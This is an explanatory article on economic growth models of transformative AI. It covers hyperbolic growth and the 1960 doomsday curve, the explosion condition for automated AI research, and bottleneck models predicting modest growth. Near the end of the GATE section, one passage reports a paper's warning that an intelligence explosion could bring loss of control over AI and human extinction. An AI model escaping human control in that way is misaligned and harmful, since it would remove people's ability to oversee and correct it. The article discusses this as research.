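# Economic growth models of transformative AI, with and without instability, concentration and extinction risk

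## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and what pricing in a risk means

Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Economists, AI researchers and investors have modelled how it would affect economic growth, with results ranging from an extra fraction of a percentage point a year to output heading towards infinity within a decade. Most of these models leave out financial crises, the concentration of income and power, and human extinction. A smaller group includes at least one of these, and those models often lead to a different assessment of the same growth. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, shows the whole range on one chart of American living standards to 2050. It includes a "benign"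 singularity in which machines end scarcity, human extinction, and a scenario they found more reasonable, in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade.

### Output and what produces it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the total for the whole world. Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in that value after inflation. Wynne and Derr note that American GDP per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer.

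Growth models start from a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs that make it. The standard one, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

$$Y = A \, K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and $L$ is labour. $A$ is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of combined labour and capital. It rises when somebody finds a better way of using the same machines and the same hours. The exponent $\alpha$ is usually about a third. If firms compete and pay each input what it adds to output, $\alpha$ is also the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital, and the remaining two-thirds or so is the labour share, the fraction that goes to workers.

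The equation also splits growth into its sources. If TFP grows by 1% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, output grows by about 2.7% a year (1 + (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1)).

Doubling capital and labour doubles output, since a second identical factory with an identical workforce makes the same amount again. Both factories can use the same designs, which is why economists call ideas "nonrival". So if the larger economy also comes up with better designs, output more than doubles. This property, called increasing returns to scale, makes accelerating growth possible.

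### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

An economy growing exponentially has a constant growth rate, so at 2% a year its output doubles about every 35 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as output rises. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to output. If it starts at 2% a year, it reaches 4% once output has doubled, so the next doubling takes half as long.

| Year | Output, hyperbolic | Growth rate, hyperbolic | Output, exponential at 2% |
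|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 2.1 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 2.4 |
| 46.7 | 15 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

Under hyperbolic growth, the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 50 years. Mathematicians call year 50 a singularity. Exponential and hyperbolic growth look fairly similar for the first couple of decades, which is part of why people disagree about which path the world is on.

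The general equation is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

so that the growth rate equals $s\,y^{B}$. With $B = 0$ growth is exponential, and the table uses $B = 1$. Any $B$ above zero produces a singularity, at a distance of $1/(B \times g)$ years, where $g$ is the current growth rate. A weaker feedback only postpones the date: with $B = 0.5$ and 2% growth it is 100 years away, and with $B = 0.1$ it is 500. (In models of automated AI research, whether growth explodes comes down to a similar condition on the strength of the feedback.) Actual output can't be infinite, of course. A singularity in an equation means that something the equation leaves out must take over before that date.

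People use the word "explosive" both for this and for something much weaker. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. That is about ten times the present rate, and at 30% the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same threshold. An economy that grew by exactly 30% a year for a century would meet this threshold without having a singularity. Growth along a hyperbola with a very small $B$ might stay below 30% for centuries, even though the hyperbola has a singularity. In the table, growth passes 30% a little over three years before the singularity. Below, "explosive growth" means Davidson's threshold and "singularity" means the mathematical kind.

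### Doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026

World population is the best-known case of a hyperbola fitted to real data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, predicted in *Science* that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Crowding slows the growth of animals in a confined space because they compete, but the three argued that people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might solve its problems better and grow faster. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that they tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population from the past 2,000 years. The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. According to a *Science* news report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will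 End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster then looked for a suitable day in that range and found a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday.

The predicted day has now passed. The curve implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, but DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the actual population in autumn 2026 was about 8.3 billion.

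The trend broke because prosperity stopped turning into births. For most of history a better way to grow wheat ended up as more people, with little change in how well they lived. In the last century or so the pattern flipped, and in most of the world women now have fewer children while living standards rise. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak of world population growth to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and says the rate has since halved. (The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites, puts the peak in the early 1960s.)

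The forecast stayed accurate until about 1993, a quarter of a century after growth had peaked. The formula explains why. Von Foerster's best fit had $B$ almost exactly equal to 1, so the growth rate on the curve is one divided by the years left. In 1968, with 59 years left, that was 1.7%, and the real population was growing faster. By 1993, with 34 years left, the curve implied about 2.9%. Actual growth was far lower by then. *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) shows it falling from 1.8% in about 1988 to 1.25% in 2005. The mechanism had therefore failed well before the size of the population departed from the curve, and someone who checked only the size would have trusted the curve for a couple of decades too long.

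People still disagree about what to learn from the failure. In an October 2026 essay for *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall argued that the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook passing circumstances for permanent ones. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports his example of an observer in 200 BCE who, by extrapolating the trends since the invention of farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall wants the same caution for forecasts of AI, according to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that the 1960 paper was partly a joke and that von Foerster expected some social or ecological limit to curb the growth. Rocha seems right about the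 intent, but this doesn't justify extending a similar curve as a serious forecast.

There is also some doubt about how much of historical growth was hyperbolic. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko reanalyzed population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found roughly exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, and a true hyperbola only from around 1700. The singularity in his fit falls in 2030.

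### From population to output

In 1993, Michael Kremer proposed an economic mechanism for the pattern. A larger population produces more ideas, which improve technology. Better technology can then feed a larger population, which produces still more ideas. Kremer compared this model with population figures going back a million years.

Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replaced population with gross world product because he considered output a better measure of the capacity to innovate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and adds random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that an epidemic can delay an invention by a thousand years and change everything after it. Roodman hoped that randomness would make the singularity possible rather than inevitable, but the estimated probability that output never explodes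 is about 1 in 10^69. His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output is 2047 (give or take 16 years).

That last number deserves no weight as a forecast, because it assumes that the form of the equation is correct, which is in doubt. Roodman's own tests show where the equation fails. He refitted it using only the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what came next. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the industrial take-off was more abrupt than the model predicted. Since 1990, four readings in a row have been lower than predicted. The early data are also thin. The figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars.

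The recent misfit is large. With $B = 0.55$, a singularity 28 years after 2019 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 itself. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Putting 3.7% into the same formula moves the singularity to the late 2060s. (This ignores the random shocks and the depreciation term in Roodman's model, so it is only a rough check.)

### What the fits can say about AI

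These curves contain no information about AI, but they do give a reason not to treat 2% annual growth as fixed. Growth has sped up a great deal over the very long run. I find Roodman's theoretical point more persuasive than the curve. If every input in a standard growth model responds to output, steady growth essentially never occurs. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input, usually population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

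One reader, commenting on a repost of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, objects that the elaborate statistics don't make its underlying assumption any truer. Anyone who assumes that growth is proportional to innovative effort, and that effort rises with population size, can derive the explosion in a few lines.

The question is therefore whether this feedback exists today. Davidson, in the forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, points out that in the most plausible models each new idea takes more effort than the last. Population must then grow exponentially just to keep growth steady, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is not surprising. The same models can also fit the long-run acceleration, because growth in them accelerates if more output leads to more people, as it did for most of history but no longer does.

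AI could restore it, because a richer economy can buy more computers even though it can't buy more adult workers. If computers can do workers' jobs, labour grows along with output, as capital already does. Epoch AI bases its case for explosive growth on this argument, and says labour is probably the only major input that nobody can readily scale up today. Its reviewers still put the odds of 30% growth this century at only about even. Their main reasons for doubt include regulation, slow automation, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what users intend, and an unforeseen bottleneck (an input that stays scarce and limits total output). Fitting a curve to past output can't resolve these doubts. It also can't predict when AI that replaces workers will arrive, so the fact that 2047 is close to some forecasts of advanced AI doesn't independently support those forecasts.

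### Three ways to price in a risk

A forecast prices in a risk if its final figure depends on the probability of that risk and the damage it would do. The Dallas Fed chart has a line for extinction, but Wynne and Derr attach no probability to it, and their figure of 0.3 points would be the same without that line. Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither of the chart's two extreme lines comes from a model.

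Pricing a risk usually requires a measure of how good or bad outcomes are for people. Economists call it utility, and the usual form is

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is consumption and $\gamma$ is risk aversion, the speed at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula becomes the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling is worth the same to rich and poor alike. Above 1, utility has a ceiling. At $\gamma = 2$, doubling someone's consumption is worth as much to them as all further increases put together, up to infinity. A singularity in output is then a modest gain in welfare, which is why this one parameter matters so much in Charles Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction.

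The most direct method is to list scenarios, give each a probability and take the average. Suppose AI brings a 90% chance that consumption quadruples over 25 years and a 10% chance of a crash that halves it. The boom alone means growth of 5.7% a year, and averaging consumption over both scenarios lowers this only to 5.3%. Averaging utility gives the crash more weight. For the same two scenarios, the riskless growth rate that people would value as much as the gamble, called certainty-equivalent growth, is 4.8% a year at $\gamma = 1$, 3.5% at $\gamma = 2$ and 1.6% at $\gamma = 3$.

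Extinction doesn't fit this formula well, since the logarithm of zero consumption is minus infinity and even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else. Modellers therefore add a constant for the value of being alive and treat extinction as the loss of all later utility. This leads to a second method, a hazard rate in a welfare sum. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens if it hasn't happened yet. Welfare is the sum of utility over all future years, with later years marked down at a discount rate $\rho$:

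$$W = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-(\rho + h)t}\, u(c_t)\, dt$$

The hazard rate $h$ acts exactly like an addition to the discount rate, because utility in year $t$ counts only if people survive to year $t$. With a discount rate of 1% and utility constant at 1 a year, total discounted utility is 100 if there is no hazard. A permanent hazard of 1% a year cuts it to 50, whereas a single 1% chance of extinction today cuts it only to 99. The two are easily confused because "a 1% risk" can mean either. The permanent hazard reduces the value of growth more than the value of today's consumption level, because the benefits of growth come later. With logarithmic utility, it cuts the value of today's consumption level by half and the value of growth by three-quarters.

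Buyers and sellers also price in risk when they trade assets. Suppose an asset pays $D$ a year, the payments grow at rate $g$, and investors require a return of $r$. The price is $D/(r-g)$. With a required return of 7% and growth of 3%, the price is 25 times the yearly payment. If there is also a chance $h$ each year that the payments stop for good, the price is $D/(r+h-g)$, and an $h$ of 1% lowers it to 20 times the yearly payment. Investors also care whether an asset pays in good times or bad. In the boom-and-crash example with $\gamma = 2$, one more unit of consumption is worth 64 times as much in the crash as in the boom, so investors will pay heavily for assets that keep their value in a crash and demand a higher $r$ from assets that fail along with everything else.

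An asset's price alone is not enough to infer the hazard investors have priced in. An asset with a 1% hazard and 3% growth sells for 20, but so does one with no hazard and 2% growth.

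## The 2026 model in which automated research makes growth explode

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add research to the feedback loop between output and computers, and calculate how much of that research AI would have to automate before growth accelerates by itself. They estimate that automating a little over 20% of computer hardware research would be enough, while automating all AI software research would only just reach the threshold. The two differ because easy ideas run out at different rates in each kind of research.

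### Research that improves the researchers

The model builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote in 2017. They describe production as a long list of tasks, and automation as machines taking over tasks from workers. If machines do every task in making goods, output is proportional to the number of machines, and the growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves but remains finite. If machines also do the research, the equations can produce a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite by a particular date.

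The simplest case has one equation. Let $A$ be the quality of some technology, with a fixed number of people working to improve it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}$$

The growth rate is then $kA^{-\beta}$, where $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures diminishing returns to research. After each doubling of $A$, it takes $2^{\beta}$ times as much research to keep the growth rate constant. If $\beta$ is above zero and the research staff is fixed, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises, so a technology whose growth depends only on its own level explodes only if there are no diminishing returns at all. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion doesn't follow if ideas get harder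 to find.

The result changes if better technology also means more researchers. AI researchers are programs, so software that needs half the computing power lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the algebra: replace the fixed staff with computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{1-\beta}$. Progress now accelerates whenever $\beta$ is below 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, a doubling of efficiency doubles the staff and makes further progress 1.4 times as hard, so progress runs 1.4 times as fast. At $\beta = 2$, further progress becomes four times as hard and runs at half speed. (Here $\beta$ also includes the waste when several researchers chase the same idea.)

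Davidson and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 3.1 for research in the economy generally, 0.2 for hardware and 1 for AI software. After each doubling of the technology, steady progress therefore takes 8.6 times as much general research, twice as much software research, and only 15% more hardware research. The figures for general research and hardware match those in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so the increase works out to about 15% per doubling. The software figure rests on weaker evidence, from a study of computer chess.

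### Spillovers, reinvestment and the explosion condition

The amount of work AI can do depends on its effective computing power, which is the product of software efficiency, hardware performance per dollar and the stock of machines that people have paid for. An increase in any of the three expands the AI workforce in every kind of research. For example, better chips can run more AI programmers, who make software more efficient, and the same chips can then run more AI chip designers.

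If effective computing power rises by 1% and AI does a fraction $f_S$ of software research, software research effort rises by $f_S$ percent. Software then improves by $f_S/\beta_S$ percent before diminishing returns use up the gain. Hardware works the same way. Both are part of effective computing power, so these improvements raise it further.

The economic loop runs through output. If AI does a fraction $f_Y$ of the work in producing goods and services, and labour accounts for a share $\ell$ of production, the same 1% raises output by $\ell f_Y$ percent. General research adds another $f_A/\beta_A$ percent. People reinvest part of the extra output in machines, which produce more output, and this multiplies both gains by $1/\ell$. Growth explodes if the original 1% comes back as more than 1%:

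$$\frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + f_Y + \frac{f_A}{\ell\,\beta_A} > 1$$

The subscripts stand for software research, hardware research, production and general research. The condition takes this form if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which is the borderline between complements and substitutes. With a labour share of about 0.6, it gives these thresholds:

| What AI takes over | Feedback if AI does all of it | Share needed if AI does nothing else |
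|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 / 1 = 1.00 | 100%, exactly on the line |
| Hardware research | 1 / 0.2 = 5.00 | 20% |
| Production | 1.00 | 100%, exactly on the line |
| General research | 1 / (0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 | never enough |
| Software and hardware research | 6.00 | 17% |
| All four equally | 7.54 | 13% |

Automation of 13% everywhere is enough to make growth explode mostly because of hardware, which supplies about two-thirds of the total feedback. If the diminishing returns in hardware were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50% for hardware research alone and from 13% to 22% for automation everywhere. The 0.2 figure describes half a century of shrinking transistors, and nobody knows whether it will hold for whatever comes next.

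The hardware loop is also slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that developers can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. The condition determines whether growth will eventually accelerate but not how long that takes, so an economy that barely meets it could wait a long time before growth changes dramatically.

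In this model, $f$ measures how strongly research effort responds to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a firm that minimises its costs, this response equals the input's share of spending. Twenty percent automation therefore means that AI labour accounts for a fifth of the cost of hardware research, which is much harder to reach than having software do a fifth of the tasks. This explains why no explosion followed when chip designers began letting software lay out circuits decades ago, even though that looks like more than 20% automation.

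### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate the model, calibrated to trends in AI progress. Assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In the condition above, software contributes 1.00, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33.

Fully automated software research on a fixed stock of computers keeps software improving at a constant rate, because the AI workforce and the difficulty of finding ideas both double with each doubling of software efficiency. The rate rises only if something else increases computing power. The 5% automation elsewhere therefore matters a lot, because it lets better AI speed up the growth of computing power, which in turn speeds up software progress.

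The simulation's six years start from 100% automation of research, which nobody has reached. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

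Ord gives a reason to doubt the singularity even if the rest of the model is right. In a continuous equation, every improvement feeds back instantly, but AI developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

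The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double computing speed in two years, they then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on, so computing speed reaches infinity after four years. This can't happen if a trip around the loop has any minimum time. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can shorten or skip some of them, for example by improving a model after training, but presumably not indefinitely.

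Growth can still be extraordinary. For example, if the yearly increase equals the square of the current level, a level that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one year in continuous time. If the feedback arrives only once a year, the level rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over four years. It grows faster than any exponential but stays finite. Ord's result therefore casts much more doubt on any predicted date for reaching infinity than on growth of 30% a year. He also points out that models of this kind include the amount of AI labour but not gains in intelligence, so they may understate what is possible.

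### How fast automation has to advance

The percentages in the table apply only if computing power can keep making up for scarce human work. If research tasks are complements, it can do so only up to a point, and no fixed percentage of automation is enough to make growth explode. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

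Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts a number on "sufficiently fast" for AI research. Let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and $\alpha$ the share of tasks AI can do. Even with unlimited computing power, research output can't exceed what the human staff could do alone by more than a factor of

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

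With his baseline $\sigma$ of 0.61, automating half of the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. These gains are large but happen only once. Sustained acceleration requires the human share of the work to keep shrinking, by at least 24% each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli estimates that it shrinks by about 60%. He bases this on the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He assumes that longer tasks become rarer in research work at the same rate as they do among METR's 96 test tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates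 about 60% of the work still left to people.

This is a strong assumption. Research includes choosing what to work on and judging unclear results, and task length may be a poor measure of whether AI can do either. Still, the estimate is more than three times the required value, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were a good deal too high.

Fast automation isn't enough either in his model, because efficiency also has to improve fast enough. Computers are in limited supply, so if AI can do more tasks but needs as much computing power for each, the AI workforce is spread more thinly. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations, and this leads back to the software figure of 1.

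### The uncertain returns to software research

Researchers usually report the inverse of $\beta$, the return to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Fully automated software research accelerates by itself if the return is above 1. Tadepalli compares estimates from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). The table's last column applies the explosion condition to the low end of each range to show how much of hardware research, general research and production AI would also have to automate.

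| Estimate | Field | Central return | Range | Automation needed elsewhere at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 7% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | None |

Davidson and colleagues take their value of about 1 from a chess study whose central estimate is 0.83. At 0.83, fully automated software research would slow down without automation elsewhere. Growth would still explode in the six-year scenario, because 5% automation elsewhere contributes 0.33 and software needs to supply only the other 0.67. The low ends of the ranges for chess and for one of the vision estimates are below 0.67. The general result therefore holds across more of the estimated range than the claim about software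 alone, but not all of it.

Most of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the yearly reduction in the computing power needed for a given capability. Several are around threefold, and one from 2026 is tenfold. Another study looks at the algorithms used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It finds a 2.5-fold yearly reduction at the scale of the largest models and a 1.5-fold reduction at small scale. If research inputs triple each year, a tenfold reduction implies a return of 2.1, and a 2.5-fold reduction implies 0.83.

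Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws all his inputs at random from their ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which describes past AI development. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

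### Computing power for experiments

AIs that do research need computers both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If experiments strongly complement ideas, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

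More efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, so the constraint applies only if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that explosive growth through software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow. Nobody has established whether they do. Tests on small models may miss what matters at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

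The explosion condition shows how much depends on this. Suppose that experiments account for a share $s$ of software research effort and that better software doesn't make them any cheaper. Software at $\beta = 1$ then improves at $1/s$ times the growth rate of raw computing power. In the six-year scenario, the feedback becomes

$$0.33 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

This is above 1 only if $s$ is less than about 49%. One 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If experiments made up most of the rest, the feedback would be about 0.8 and the scenario would fail. This is a pessimistic case, since it ignores that more efficient software makes experiments cheaper. But it seems a more serious threat to the six-year result than the difference between a software return of 0.83 and one of 1.

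### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues test the software loop against recent data. (Halperin is an author of both papers, so this is not an outside check.) They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
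- the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index
- the number of points that come from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency

The product has to exceed 1, so one more index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper uses reports of how much AI speeds up engineers to estimate a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared. This makes the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be, and the paper finds that it has been getting stronger.

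Choosing a different published value for one input would reverse this conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and the other values stay the same, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. The requirement could also be higher than estimated, because if research inputs have grown much faster than threefold, the true return to research is lower. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The 9% depends on what engineers say about their own productivity. Survey estimates of the gain range from 1.4 to 2 times for technical workers generally and reach about four times at Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues say the magnitudes are hard to interpret.

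The test leaves out the economic loop, which they expect to be slower. The wider economy shows little sign of this loop so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop exists within the AI industry, where better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Most of that money comes from investors, so for now the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

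Faster AI research might also raise output less than Davidson and colleagues assume. AI may become very good at tasks with quickly checkable answers, such as speeding up code, without improving as much at the work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic progress could then accelerate without a similar acceleration in output. Some gains are also limited. If code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, rewriting it can at most double its speed. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't yet improve.

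### GATE, a numerical counterpart

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) simulates a similar economy year by year. Spending on chips and software research produces effective computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies the labour to do them. Automation raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Investors in the model look ahead when choosing how much to spend.

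With the default settings, growth in world output passes 30% a year while people still do part of the work. The model's optimal investment in AI is also far higher than what companies actually invest, because its investors foresee the boom. GATE reaches explosive growth even though it treats tasks as complements, because AI keeps taking over more of the human tasks that hold output back. Tadepalli takes his elasticity of 0.61 from GATE.

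GATE includes some frictions that slow the boom and that the explosion condition leaves out. Expanding the capital stock quickly is expensive, so the economy can't immediately turn a year's output into data centres. Users can also set the model so that workers have more trouble moving to tasks AI hasn't taken over, and so that investors are unsure whether AI will keep improving. But GATE assumes that enough computing power eventually automates every task, and someone who doubts that will find little in the simulation to change their mind.

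None of these models includes a financial crash, a war, or a hazard rate for extinction. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote the 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues, which warns that an intelligence explosion could lead to a loss of control over AI and, at the extreme, human extinction. Their growth model has no term for either, so its singularity would arrive within the same six years whether the chance of extinction along the way was zero or 50%.

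## Why bottleneck models predict single-digit growth

Charles Jones expects AI to raise growth only modestly in the medium term, although he co-wrote the 2017 paper on which Davidson and colleagues based their model of a singularity. Both use the same task-based theory, but Jones gives more weight to the tasks that machines can't yet do. If output requires every task, the tasks that still need people limit total output however cheap the others become, and growth speeds up a lot only when few tasks still need people.

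### Acemoglu's estimate of under 1% in ten years

The lowest well-known forecast comes from a simpler calculation. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize that year, multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, gives the result as a 0.71% rise in productivity over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, at a time when official American forecasts put growth slightly below 2%, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*

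The share of tasks has two parts. As Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* explains, about a fifth of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and firms can profitably automate only about a quarter of those soon. This leaves roughly 5% of the economy. For the saving, Acemoglu used early experiments in which AI tools cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total saving is about 15%:

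$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.15 \approx 0.7\%$$

This calculation is sound for small changes. If a task that makes up 5% of costs becomes 15% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.75% fewer resources. The calculation leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research.

At least two of the inputs are now outdated. The exposure ratings and the experiments date from about 2023, before AI agents could write and test software largely by themselves. Technical workers now report being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, which would save 29% to 50% of their time, though their work is the kind that suits AI best. There is less evidence that firms can profitably automate more than a quarter of the exposed tasks, since most executives still report no effect on productivity.

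Acemoglu also expected AI to do well only at "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success, and to do no better than an average person at "hard" ones, such as diagnosing a cough. Shenk cites AI passing medical licensing and bar exams as evidence against this. That evidence is weak because exams have answer keys, which give them the clear measure of success that "easy" tasks have.

Doubling all three inputs makes the total eight times as high, or 5.7% over ten years, which is still less than 0.6 points a year. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points a year, and growth reaches 18% a year in scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek. That is about 250 times the yearly rate in Acemoglu's original estimate. Shenk gives the gap as 25-fold, but that figure compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate. Acemoglu's method can't describe growth anywhere near Korinek's, because multiplying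 cost shares by savings is accurate only for small changes.

### What happens if 30% of tasks become free

For large changes, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the engine and wheels of a car. At 1, the fraction of income people spend on each task stays the same however cheap the task gets. Below 1, spending shifts towards the tasks that stay expensive.

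Suppose that 100 people do all the work in an economy, and AI starts doing the tasks of 30 of them for free. If those 30 can move to the remaining tasks, 100 people now do what 70 did before. With fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 100/70, or about 1.4. With a higher elasticity, the economy can also use more of the free tasks to save on the scarce ones. If $s$ is the cost share of the free tasks and $\sigma$ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

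$$(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

as long as $\sigma$ is below 1. (Tadepalli's ceiling on research output has the same form.)

| Elasticity | 30% of tasks free | 50% free | 90% free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 6 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that output keeps rising as the cost approaches zero, though large gains may require the cost to fall a long way. At an elasticity of 1, output doubles when 30% of tasks become 90% cheaper, and quadruples when they become 99% cheaper.

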